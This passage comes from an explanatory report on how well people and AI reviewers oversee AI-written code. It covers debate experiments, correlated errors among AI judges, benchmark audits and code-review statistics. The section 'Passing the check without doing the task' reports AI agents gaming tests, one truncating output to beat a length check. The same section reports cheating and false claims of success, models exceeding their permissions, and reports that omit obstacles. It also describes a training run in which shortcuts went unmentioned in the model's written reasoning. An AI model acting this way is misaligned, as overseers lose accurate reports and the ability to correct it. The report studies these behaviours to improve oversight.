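| Rahman and colleagues | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The single adviser failed because judges often followed it when it was wrong. In the COVID-19 experiment, judges who were wrong switched to the right answer 75% of the time when a correct adviser contradicted them, but judges who were right gave up their answer 51% of the time when an incorrect adviser contradicted them. Judges could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but not well enough to benefit overall.

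Debate helped in both experiments, but final accuracy was modest. Carro's judges reached 57.6%, compared with 50% for random guessing. They started below 50% partly because the researchers arranged for about half of them to hold a false general belief about the subject. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but letting the judges discuss the debate did not improve accuracy.

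Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model than the debaters, correctly answered about 85% of questions from the same collection before it read any debate. Carro's judges would have done much better by copying its answers. Copying would not help when nobody knows whether to trust the model's answer, which is the situation debate is meant for, but the comparison shows how far behind a model people can remain even with assistance.

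### Showing people the evidence

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied a task closer to everyday checking. They took 1,918 sentences that the company's Gemini models had written for users and built an AI checker to rate them as accurate or inaccurate. The checker split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web for evidence on each and combined the results. It was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote among several people.

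People's majority vote was right on 71.3% of the 280 sentences where the checker was least confident, compared with 60.5% for the checker. Using people's ratings for these sentences and the checker's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then tried nine ways of helping people with the hard sentences. Search results and quotations from sources raised individual accuracy from about 69% to 73%. Adding the checker's reasoning and verdict helped people more when the verdict was right, but made them significantly less accurate when it was wrong. Overall accuracy reached 91.3% when several people voted on each sentence with the help of quotations and search results.

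This is good evidence that AI can help people check AI. But judging from the figures, the checker misrated about 236 sentences, and it was confident about roughly 125 of them. Human ratings did not count for the sentences it was confident about, so helping people with the hard sentences could not correct its errors there. Those errors made up about three-quarters of all that remained in the best arrangement.

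The benefit also disappeared as people improved. In a later round with the same pool of participants, individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set. Quotations and search results no longer helped significantly on the hard sentences, and showing people everything, including the checker's verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than no help.

### When the model is further ahead

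It is easier to help a person who is better than the AI at part of the task than one who is worse at all of it. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro and co-authors, which found that people working with AI did worse on average than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. When the AI was better than the person, the two together usually did worse than the AI alone.

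None of the three human experiments described above varied the strength of the models. Researchers have mostly studied the effect of model strength by using weaker AI models in place of human judges. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairings of stronger debaters and weaker judges on programming problems and visual puzzles. One model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed, and the judge decided whether the answer was right.

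Adding the critic lowered the false acceptance rate by 7 to 10 percentage points in three of the five pairings. In those three, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just reporting them. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the result suggests that a more capable critic helps only if the judge can still check what it says.

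Help can also become less effective as the gap in strength between the overseer and the AI grows. In 2025, Joshua Engels and co-authors tested several forms of oversight and found that all of them succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger, though debate was the most successful at a given gap. Akbir Khan and co-authors found that judges with a single adviser became less accurate when the adviser was stronger, because they agreed with it more often whether or not it was right.

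The best form of help may depend on how capable the judge is. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a format in which two advisers work through their differences instead of trying to win. The weakest AI judges were 6.3 percentage points more accurate with it than with debate, while stronger judges were about 3 points less accurate.

AI judges are an imperfect substitute for people. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy appeared to fall from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Results with one AI judge may therefore not carry over to another, let alone to a manager reviewing a refund program.

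### AI reviewers at work

Anthropic already has a Claude reviewer read proposed changes before they enter its codebase. In a retrospective analysis, the company found that reviewing every change this way would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot site. That is a real improvement, because skilled engineers had missed those bugs, but Anthropic did not report how many false alarms the reviewer would have raised.

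AI has been especially successful at finding security flaws in older software. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model found more than 10,000 serious flaws in widely used systems, and fixing them quickly enough became harder than finding them. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the developers of PHP, the programming language used by about 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that AI had found. *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026) ranks the discovery among the most consequential made by AI in security so far.

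People also contributed to the PHP discovery. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* reported that researchers working with AI took two weeks to turn a two-year-old bug, which had stumped human developers, into working attacks. Such an attack is easy to judge because people can run it on a test computer and see whether it breaks in, but they can't test a report that software has no flaws this way.

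Approving ordinary code is closer to the second situation, and AI reviewers have done much worse at it. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had ten models review matched pairs of correct and incorrect code that agents had submitted as finished. The reviewers were right 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Seven lenient models accepted 77% to 95% of the incorrect code. The other three were stricter and caught more of it, but they rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code.

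This was a hard test because agents usually submit code only after it has passed their own tests, so the more obvious faults were probably already gone. A company faces the same situation when it asks one agent to approve another's finished work. Reliable outside feedback was more useful. When agents learned that their work had failed hidden tests and got one chance to repair it, they completed 59% of 20-request projects instead of 51%.

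A reviewer that can edit the work may make it worse. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two models solved 116 programming problems and reviewed each other's solutions without running them. Reviews by Claude Opus 4.7 raised the share of GPT-5.5's solutions that passed from 71.6% to 89.7%. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's solutions, it fixed 3 but broke 13, which lowered the share that passed from 91.4% to 82.8%. Claude's unreviewed solutions passed slightly more often than GPT-5.5's did after Claude had corrected them.

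### What a second checker is worth

Suppose two AI reviewers each miss 10% of 1,000 faults. If their misses are unrelated, 10 faults get past both. If they miss the same faults, 100 get past both, and the second reviewer catches nothing the first missed.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the cases in between. If the reviewers miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the faults, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

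p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

With two reviewers that each miss 10%, this simplifies to 0.01 + 0.09ρ.

| Correlation between misses | Faults that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 0.26 | 3.3% |
| 0.36 | 4.2% |
| 1 | 10% |

Gorbett and colleagues measured the two middle correlations. They had 15 models judge simple true-or-false claims and used a program to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. The average correlation was 0.36 between two models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. If the same values applied to code review, a second reviewer would let through three or four times as many faults as the calculation assuming independence predicts.

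Choosing a reviewer from another model family helps, but choosing a more accurate one can help more. In the example, switching families cuts the share of faults that both reviewers miss from 4.2% to 3.3%. Using a second reviewer from the same family that misses only 5% of faults cuts it to 2.9%. In the measurements, two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for two models from different families, a negligible difference.

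More capable models tend to share more of their mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. The overlap was greater among more accurate models, even when different companies had made them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with another measure.

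Better models can still leave fewer faults overall, even when their misses are more correlated. Suppose each reviewer's misses fall from 10% to 2%, while the correlation rises from 0.26 to 0.6. The share of faults that both miss falls from 3.3% to 1.2%. But the second reviewer now catches only about 40% of the faults the first missed, down from about two-thirds.

Adding many AI reviewers doesn't solve the problem, because they tend to make the same errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges (9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39)). When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, while nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. Some of these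 errors may reflect ambiguous sentences, since the answer counted as correct was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly reports that ten AI judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested whether adding a review by a different model catches more defects, using 150 defects planted in programs, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of them. Replacing one of those reviews with one by a different model raised this to 56.7%. But two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well, so the improvement may have come from that model's ability and not from using a different model. The evidence is weaker still because Song could not verify some of the original records.

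Researchers can find errors that two models share, without knowing the right answers, by showing both models a claim and its opposite. If both models accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and also that it is larger, they must share an error. Gorbett and colleagues used this test to calculate a minimum rate of shared error. The test misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, and a model that rarely contradicts itself makes most of its errors that way.

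The same difficulty affects more elaborate methods. Bowkis and colleagues argue that debate and task splitting may not be enough to supervise AI-run research, because neither has a good way to combine many pieces of evidence whose errors are related.

### Better judgement or more trust in the helper

If the manager approves the refund program after an AI review, the company's records don't show whether the manager understood the evidence or trusted the AI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a persuasive explanation could lead people to always defer to their AI assistant, which could remove the benefit of involving them.

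Deferring to an AI reviewer can still improve the results. Suppose a manager working alone accepts 60% of flawed programs, while the reviewer misses only 10%. A manager who always follows the reviewer will accept only 10%, without having become a better judge. If the company then switches to an agent whose faults the reviewer misses 80% of the time, a manager who still defers will accept 80% of the flawed programs, more than when working alone.

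In existing experiments, help has both improved people's judgement and misled them. Quotations from sources helped people in Jain's experiment without making them significantly more likely to follow the checker's mistakes. In Rahman's experiment, people gave up about half of their correct answers when a single adviser argued against them. A more decisive test would give the same people help from increasingly capable models, include cases where the helper is wrong, and measure how often people catch its mistakes.

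## Audits of AI-written software that passed its tests

To find out how reliable the tests are, researchers take code that has passed them and examine it by a stricter standard. Most of these audits use SWE-bench, the benchmark built from real bug reports. Developers had already fixed those bugs, so researchers can compare an agent's code with a fix by people who knew the software. A popular version, SWE-bench Verified, contains 500 tasks that professional developers screened.

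### A five-line function that passes its test

Django is a toolkit for building websites. One SWE-bench Verified task concerns the code that starts a database program and gives it the user's password. The password travels in an environment variable, a named piece of text that one program can hand to another. In simplified form, several agents wrote this:

```python
def open_database(password):
    env = os.environ.copy()
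    if password:
        env["PGPASSWORD"] = password
    subprocess.run(["psql"], env=env)
```

The second line copies the existing variables, the next two add the password if there is one, and the last starts the database program. The project's test sets the password to "secret" and confirms that "secret" arrives. But if a user's settings give the password as the number 12345 instead of as text, the last line fails because environment variables can hold only text, and the user can't connect. Django's developers had written `str(password)`, which turns a number into text. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found 25 agent-written fixes that left out this conversion and still passed.

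Someone reading the function could notice the fault in a minute or two. They would need to know that environment variables hold only text, see that nothing converts the password, and ask whether it is always text already. The password comes from a settings file that each user writes, so the reader also has to look there for the answer.

The C compiler that Carlini's agents wrote has 100,000 lines. At 300 lines an hour, reading it once would take about 333 hours, or more than eight working weeks. One reading might still miss faults that depend on two distant pieces of code, as when one file reads a password and another uses it. A program of that size with 5,000 functions of 20 lines each has about 12.5 million pairs of functions. Few of those pairs interact, but the reader has to work out which ones do.

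*Probe to Generate* (2026) describes another Django task, in which a patch (a change to existing code) could pass the tests by correcting only a function that makes text safe to display on a web page. A second function, which turns web addresses into links, also needed to change, but no test ran it. A reader who looked only at the changed lines could easily have approved the patch.

### What project maintainers would accept

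METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared test results with full human review in its *Research Update* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, and its code passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of its *pull requests* (proposed code changes). Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but none was ready to merge into the projects.

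Only one of those four pull requests failed to do what the task asked. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had formatting faults. The researchers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each one acceptable. The original developers had taken about 1.3 hours per task, so the agent may still have saved time. However, the sample was very small, and the reviewers did not maintain the projects.

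METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) used a better design. Four maintainers of three widely used Python projects reviewed 296 pull requests by five models, covering 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI system had written each one. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes.

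METR divided each model's acceptance rate by the 68% baseline, so a model had an adjusted score of 50% if maintainers accepted 34% of its changes. Even on this more generous scale, maintainers would have merged only about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. On average, a model's adjusted score was 24 percentage points below its test score, compared with 35 points without the adjustment.

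Some rejected changes did not fix the bug, and some broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Such conventions may reasonably matter less to a company than to a large open-source project. The agents also had only one attempt, while a developer can usually revise a change after review. The results show that test scores overstate how much finished work these agents produced, but they don't show how much of the code malfunctioned.

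The audits also don't settle whether the gap between test scores and maintainers' acceptance is growing. METR found that acceptance rose more slowly than test scores, but the difference was no longer significant when it included only the best model of each period. *Are LLMs not getting better?* reanalysed the acceptance rates and concluded that programming ability had not improved for over a year. Five models are far too few to establish that, and several generations have since replaced the newest of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

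### Adding tests to the benchmarks

Researchers count the faults that the original tests missed by writing more tests and running them on solutions that already passed. Yu and colleagues had an AI model write deliberately wrong patches that passed the existing tests, then write new tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches (about 20%) from 30 leading agents that had passed the original tests. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place. Yu and colleagues examined 100 of the rejected patches by hand and found that 47 contained faulty logic and 35 handled the main case but missed others.

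*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited solutions by newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6, to tasks from five benchmarks. An AI agent read each task's instructions, looked for requirements that a solution might break, and wrote tests for them. A test counted as valid only if the benchmark's own correct solution passed it and a second agent agreed that the instructions required the behaviour. Of 4,487 solutions that had passed the original tests, 1,545 (34%) failed at least one valid new test.

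Their counts also give a rough false acceptance rate for the original tests, assuming every solution that failed them was flawed. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, 195 flawed solutions failed and 61 passed, so the tests accepted 24% of the flawed solutions (61 of 256).

| Benchmark | Solutions that passed | Flawed share of passes | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 of 1,000 | 8% | 24% |
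| SkillsBench | 55 of 85 | 18% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 of 1,462 | 29% | 24% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 of 6,236 | 44% | 27% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 of 79 | 54% | 23% |

The false acceptance rate, the share of wrong solutions that pass the tests, hardly varies, while the flawed share of passes rises from 8% to 54%. Passes on SWE-Marathon were less reliable mainly because agents got many more of its tasks wrong. Careful test design didn't prevent this, since DeepSWE uses tests written from scratch to avoid the known weaknesses of older benchmarks. A company that gives its agents harder jobs should therefore expect a larger share of the accepted work to be flawed, even if its tests are as good as before.

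All of these tasks came with tests and a correct solution. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that benchmarks favour well-defined, self-contained tasks, while people in real workplaces may disagree about whether a job was done well. A larger share of accepted work could be flawed in those workplaces, though the share could also be smaller at a company that mostly delegates easy jobs.

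### When nobody can say whether code is wrong

Stricter tests can reject good code. Yu and colleagues inspected their new tests and found that those for 53 of the 500 tasks required details specific to the developers' own fix. They corrected these tests before reporting the results. Even the password example is debatable. The task asked for a change in how Django passes the password and, as Yu and colleagues describe it, didn't mention numbers, so the failure could be blamed on the user who left out the quotation marks.

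Different audits also give different results. Yao and colleagues ran Yu's method on three of their benchmarks, and their own audit confirmed only about half of its rejections. On SWE-bench Verified, Yu's tests rejected 20% of passing solutions, compared with 8% for Yao's. The solutions Yao and colleagues audited on that benchmark came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model, so the lower rate may reflect better code, a more lenient audit or both.

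*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 studies of whether patches that pass tests are correct. One of them, an audit called PatchDiff, examined 877 passing patches from SWE-bench Verified. Running all the projects' existing tests exposed 68 as wrong. Generated tests showed that 260 behaved differently from the developers' fix on some input. People inspected 77 of these and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, but couldn't decide about the other 51.

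Those reviewers knew exactly where the two versions differed and could see the developers' fix. They were still unsure in two-thirds of the cases, often because nobody had specified what the software should do with that input, which more reading time would not have resolved.

Benchmarks also contain errors that make agents look worse than they are. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. Some tests check for details that the instructions don't mention, so correct solutions fail. Others are too weak to catch incorrect solutions. OpenAI's AI-assisted review found this problem in 4.1% of tasks, and its human reviewers found it in 9.4%. The best score on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model scoring 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the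 broken ones.

OpenAI sells models that these benchmarks rank, which is a reason for caution. But it had recommended SWE-bench Pro in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), and it withdrew the recommendation after the audit.

### Working code with security holes

Most tests check that software does what its users want, but security also depends on what it must stop other people from doing. A test of the refund program might confirm that a customer gets $40 back without checking whether a stranger could request the same refund.

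In 2025, Mark Vero and co-authors published BaxBench, a set of 392 tasks in which models write the server side of a web application. They tested whether each program worked and then attacked it. Their attacks succeeded against about half of the programs that passed the tests.

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, also from 2025, gave agents 200 feature requests from real projects. With Claude 4 Sonnet, 61% of an agent's solutions worked, but only 10.5% were also secure, or about one in six of the working solutions. The researchers chose requests for which human programmers had originally written insecure code, so the share of secure solutions is probably much higher in ordinary work. Both studies used models that are now old, but they show why a high pass rate is poor evidence of security.

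### Passing the check without doing the task

An agent can fit its work to the tests by revising it until it passes. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment in which two models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, revised their fixes in response to AI-generated tests. For each model, revision raised the number of fixes that passed these tests by 22. But the number that passed them and then failed tests the model had not seen rose by 14 for one model and 13 for the other. About 60% of the net increase in passes therefore came from fixes that failed the unseen tests.

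Sometimes the code shows that an agent was trying to satisfy the test. Yao and colleagues audited a task in which the agent had to produce compressed data, and the test checked only that the result was shorter than a comparison file. When the output was too long, the agent's program cut off the end, which made the file useless. The agent had left the comment "Just force it to be strictly smaller if possible" beside that line of code, and anyone who read the line would have rejected the program.

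An agent may also find the answer instead of working it out. METR excluded several runs from its 2025 comparison because the agent had found the developers' fix online. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an audit of 2,385 records of agent runs, which found reward hacking or exposed answers in 67% of the records from one science benchmark. That figure includes runs in which the agent merely had access to an answer, so it doesn't measure how often agents cheated.

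The rates that Bowkis and colleagues quote for impossible tasks come from 2026 system cards, the reports that developers publish about a model's behaviour and safety. The 45% for Claude Opus 4.7 is the rate at which it tried to cheat, while the 29% for GPT-5.5 is the rate at which it falsely claimed success. A model could cheat and admit it, or fail without cheating and then claim success, so the figures don't show which model is more trustworthy.

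Newer models do better on some of these measures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether models stay within their permissions when a task is hard or impossible. Without the safeguards OpenAI adds to its products, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its permissions in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. This is a large improvement, but the test is OpenAI's own, and even 100 cases without a violation would be compatible with a true violation rate of 3%.

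Omissions from a model's report can also mislead people. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that blocked their work, such as a missing file. Suppose the agent writing the refund program can't find the file of voucher prices and uses full prices instead. If it doesn't mention this, the manager has no reason to check refunds on discounted purchases. OpenAI says extra instructions in its Codex agent substantially reduce these omissions.

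In October 2026, Google reported an accident that suggests how training can make such problems harder to see. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts mistakenly covered a model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who monitored only the written reasoning would have greatly overestimated the improvement. A single training run can't show how common this effect is, but Google cites the accident as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning.

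### Comparison with human code

People also write faulty code that passes tests. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,375 human-written programs that the programming contest site AtCoder had accepted as correct. Tests written by one AI agent exposed faults in 589 of them, or 2.9%. Five agents together found 906 faulty programs, or 4.4%.

These rates are lower than those for AI-written code on any of Yao's benchmarks, but the comparison is biased against the agents because contest problems are small and precisely specified, and experts write their tests. Among these audits, only METR's compares human-written and AI-written code directly. Maintainers rejected 32% of the human-written changes and, without any adjustment, about two-thirds of the AI-written ones that had passed the tests. This comparison is also biased against the agents, because only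 the human-written changes had already passed a review.

The quality of AI-written code has probably improved since then. Among the models METR compared, Claude Opus 4 differed from Claude 3.7 Sonnet mainly in that changes that would have failed the tests now passed them, with poor code quality as their only problem. According to Vals AI, a company that tests models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol now pass at least 90% of SWE-bench Verified tasks at every level of difficulty.

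The same two models score much lower on a benchmark that also judges how well the code is written. Snorkel AI (2026), which created the benchmark, reported in July that both models produced what it calls a "tasteful" solution to 34.7% of the tasks. The tasks differ from those in SWE-bench Verified, so the stricter standard may explain only part of the gap.

### What generated tests and specifications can catch

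AI-written tests are good enough to be useful. On AtCoder programs with known faults, tests by each of Xie's five agents caught 92–93% of the faults, compared with 93.6% for the site's official tests. The agents' tests and the official tests each caught faults that the other missed. But the agents' tests also raised many false alarms. Xie and colleagues discarded 1,094 reports of faults in accepted programs because the tests used inputs that the contest rules did not allow.

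Generated tests are also cheap. Judging from Yao and colleagues' figures, their full audit cost about $9 per passing solution on the three benchmarks for which they compared costs. A version that reused tests across solutions cost about $1.40 and found 72% of the flawed solutions that the full audit found. However, the full audit had accepted about half of the solutions that this version rejected.

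A company with new software usually can't copy these methods exactly, because the auditors checked their new tests against at least one correct solution. Nobody has a correct version of the refund program to compare with the agent's. Asking the agent to review its own work is a poor substitute, because Cuadron and Gupta found that three GPT reviewers accepted 68–82% of their own wrong code but only 37–52% of wrong code by other authors.

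Some checks don't need a correct solution to compare against. Wu and colleagues cite a tool that checks only for crashes and unsafe use of memory, and it rejected 321 of 427 patches that researchers had labelled as wrong. It can't detect other errors, such as a program refunding the wrong amount.

A formal specification covers more because it states rules that must hold for every input. In the password example, a developer could declare that a password may be text or a number and that environment variables must be text. A type checker, a program that compares such declarations with the code, would flag the faulty line without running it. But if the developer declares that passwords are always text, the type checker will accept that line, and a user whose settings contain the number 12345 still won't connect.

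## What review records show in software projects and AI companies

A type checker can enforce only rules that somebody has written down, so most software teams also have a second person read a change before merging it. This *code review* is meant to catch faults, keep the code consistent and make sure that somebody besides the author understands it. The reviewer can approve the change, ask for revisions or comment on particular lines. Sites that host software projects record each step, so researchers can study review across thousands of projects.

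In 2014 Shane McIntosh and co-authors found that greater participation in review predicted fewer defects after release in three open-source projects. Review may not be the reason, because a team that discusses changes carefully probably writes and tests them carefully too. In 2013 Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird found that reviewers' main difficulty was understanding the change. This is likely to get harder as agents submit longer changes.

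### How many changes a person reviews

Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs of declining review in 2,135 public projects run by 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026. They counted a change as AI-assisted if it carried a trace of an AI tool, such as a note naming Claude as co-author. By this measure, about 17% of changes submitted in the last quarter of the study were AI-assisted.

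The true share is higher, because some tools leave no trace and some ways of merging code erase the traces that others leave. Among regular contributors with detected AI use, the median amount of code submitted per quarter tripled between early 2024 and spring 2026. Among those without detected use, it rose to 2.3 times its earlier level, which suggests that some of them were using AI too.

The table leaves out 42 accounts that merged at least 300 changes in a single quarter. The per-change figures are calculated from the study's monthly data.

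| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged changes that another person reviewed | 77% | 79% | 71% |
| Average lines per reviewed change | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Comments per reviewed change | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |

The first row shows *review coverage*, the share of work that a person has examined at a stated depth. The depth here is slight, since a bare approval by anyone other than the author counts. Coverage held near 80% throughout for changes without detected AI use. It was usually lower for AI-assisted changes, by a median of 8.1 percentage points.

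That gap disappeared when Bodkin and colleagues weighted each project by its number of core contributors instead of its number of changes. Coverage in June 2026 was then 78% for both kinds of change. For example, suppose one project reviews 90% of its changes and another reviews 50%, and neither treats AI-assisted changes differently. If the first merges 900 ordinary changes and 100 AI-assisted ones, and the second merges 300 and 100, overall coverage is 80% for ordinary changes and 70% for AI-assisted ones. The gap may therefore reflect where people use AI most rather than how reviewers respond to it. Either way, projects merged a larger share of AI-assisted changes than of ordinary ones without review.

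Review coverage was much lower for the 42 high-volume accounts. People reviewed about half of these accounts' merged changes in early 2024 but only 20% in June 2026, while the accounts' share of all merged changes rose from about 5% to 15%. Bodkin and colleagues did not examine what these accounts submitted, so the drop is not necessarily due to AI.

With these accounts included, coverage across the whole sample fell from 76% to 68%, but in the 332 projects active in every quarter, it rose from 76% to 78%. The overall decline therefore seems to come mainly from projects that became active later.

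### Why there are fewer comments per line

By June 2026, review comments per thousand lines had fallen to 46% of their early-2024 level for changes without detected AI use, and to 36% for AI-assisted changes. Bodkin and colleagues think this suggests that reviewers are paying less attention. But the ratio also falls when changes get longer, even if reviewers are as attentive as before.

The ratio of comments to length fell mostly because changes got longer. If reviewers had kept leaving 1.45 comments on each change, longer changes alone would have cut the ratio to 61% of its earlier level for ordinary changes and 47% for AI-assisted ones. The rest of the decline came from reviewers leaving about a quarter fewer comments per change. By June 2026, the two kinds of change received almost the same number of comments per change, so the remaining difference between their ratios is almost entirely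 due to length.

A drop of a quarter could have harmless causes. Automated reviewers may now raise the small points first, and the study excludes their comments. Better code also needs fewer comments. The line counts include program-generated files that nobody would normally read, so the code that needs reading may have grown less than the averages have.

On the other hand, if faults are as common per line as before, a 772-line change contains about twice as many as a 366-line one. A reviewer who leaves fewer comments on the longer change is probably catching a smaller share of its faults. At 300 lines an hour, the longer change takes more than two and a half hours to read, compared with about one and a quarter for the shorter one. The records don't show how long reviewers spent.

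At the 718 firms that Chen and Stratton studied, by contrast, reviews took longer and drew more comments after the firms adopted agents. Firms can pay reviewers, while many open-source projects depend on volunteers. The samples also differ in other ways, so neither result should be generalized to software development as a whole.

Neither kind of record shows whether the reviewer understood the change. A reviewer who approves it without comment may have studied it for an hour or glanced at it for ten seconds, and one who leaves three comments may have corrected only the spelling. To find out, somebody has to ask the reviewer to explain the change, as Bodkin and colleagues propose in their comprehension audits.

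### What the AI companies report about themselves

Public projects also reveal little about the companies that delegate the most work, because those companies keep most of their code private. Outsiders have to rely on the figures the companies choose to publish.

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged at Anthropic. The typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Anthropic also expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

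In March 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* described code review as a bottleneck and reported that customers said many changes were skimmed rather than read carefully. The share of Anthropic's own pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after it introduced its automated reviewer, though a person still had to approve each pull request.

The 16% is not unusually low, since people commented on particular lines in 20–26% of the open-source changes outside the high-volume accounts. The increase suggests that human reviewers had been passing over much that was worth mentioning. But a reviewer that comments more often is not necessarily right more often, and Anthropic did not report in that comparison how many of the comments led to a correction. The increase also does not show whether people were paying less attention, as they could have been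 if they came to rely on the automated reviewer.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures delegation by time. In mid-August 2026, agents in the company's research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents had run for less total time than people worked. At the August ratio, a researcher who spent two hours a day checking agent work would have about five minutes for each hour the agents ran. Running time is only a rough guide to how much there is to check, because an agent may wait an hour for an experiment to finish and then report one number.

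Another measure is how much of a task the agent handles. Bodkin and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that by August 2026 Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work. This means Claude completes most of a task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. They point out that a person can do all this without understanding the work, and that no leading AI company had published a measure of whether its staff understand what agents produce.

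### Fewer corrections can mean two things

Over a year, Anthropic's staff corrected, redirected or took over from Claude less and less often, even on the most complex tasks. Anthropic treats this as evidence that Claude's code works. But the number of corrections, like a pass rate, depends on how well people check the work as well as on how good the work is.

Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in 30 of 100 sessions, and engineers notice and correct 80% of those mistakes. They correct 24 and miss 6. A year later, they correct only 12 in 100 sessions, which could mean that the agent makes fewer mistakes or that the engineers notice fewer of them. If the agent now makes 15 mistakes and the engineers still notice 80%, they miss 3. If the agent still makes 30 and the engineers notice only 40%, they miss 18.

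Anthropic also reports that the success rate on the most open-ended tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, reaching 76% in May 2026. Another copy of Claude grades each session and counts it as a success if the agent clearly did what the user asked without needing correction. This grader might catch a mistake that the engineer missed. But models from the same family tend to miss the same mistakes, and a session looks more successful when the engineer fails to object.

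Some of the improvement is surely real. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold, and lax checking would not produce that result.

OpenAI also used an AI system to judge success, but counted only tasks whose actual outcome the system could determine. This is a stronger test, though it leaves out the tasks that are hardest to evaluate. Over the most recent six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. At least on those tasks, researchers were still following the work closely enough to change its direction.

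### Code quality after projects adopt AI tools

Review should also affect the code itself, so researchers can measure code before and after a project adopts AI. Because growing projects tend to accumulate problems even without AI, researchers use *difference-in-differences*, which compares the change in projects that adopted a tool with the change over the same months in similar projects that did not. If warnings rise by 50% among adopters and by 15% among the others, the tool's estimated effect is an increase of about 30% (1.50 ÷ 1.15).

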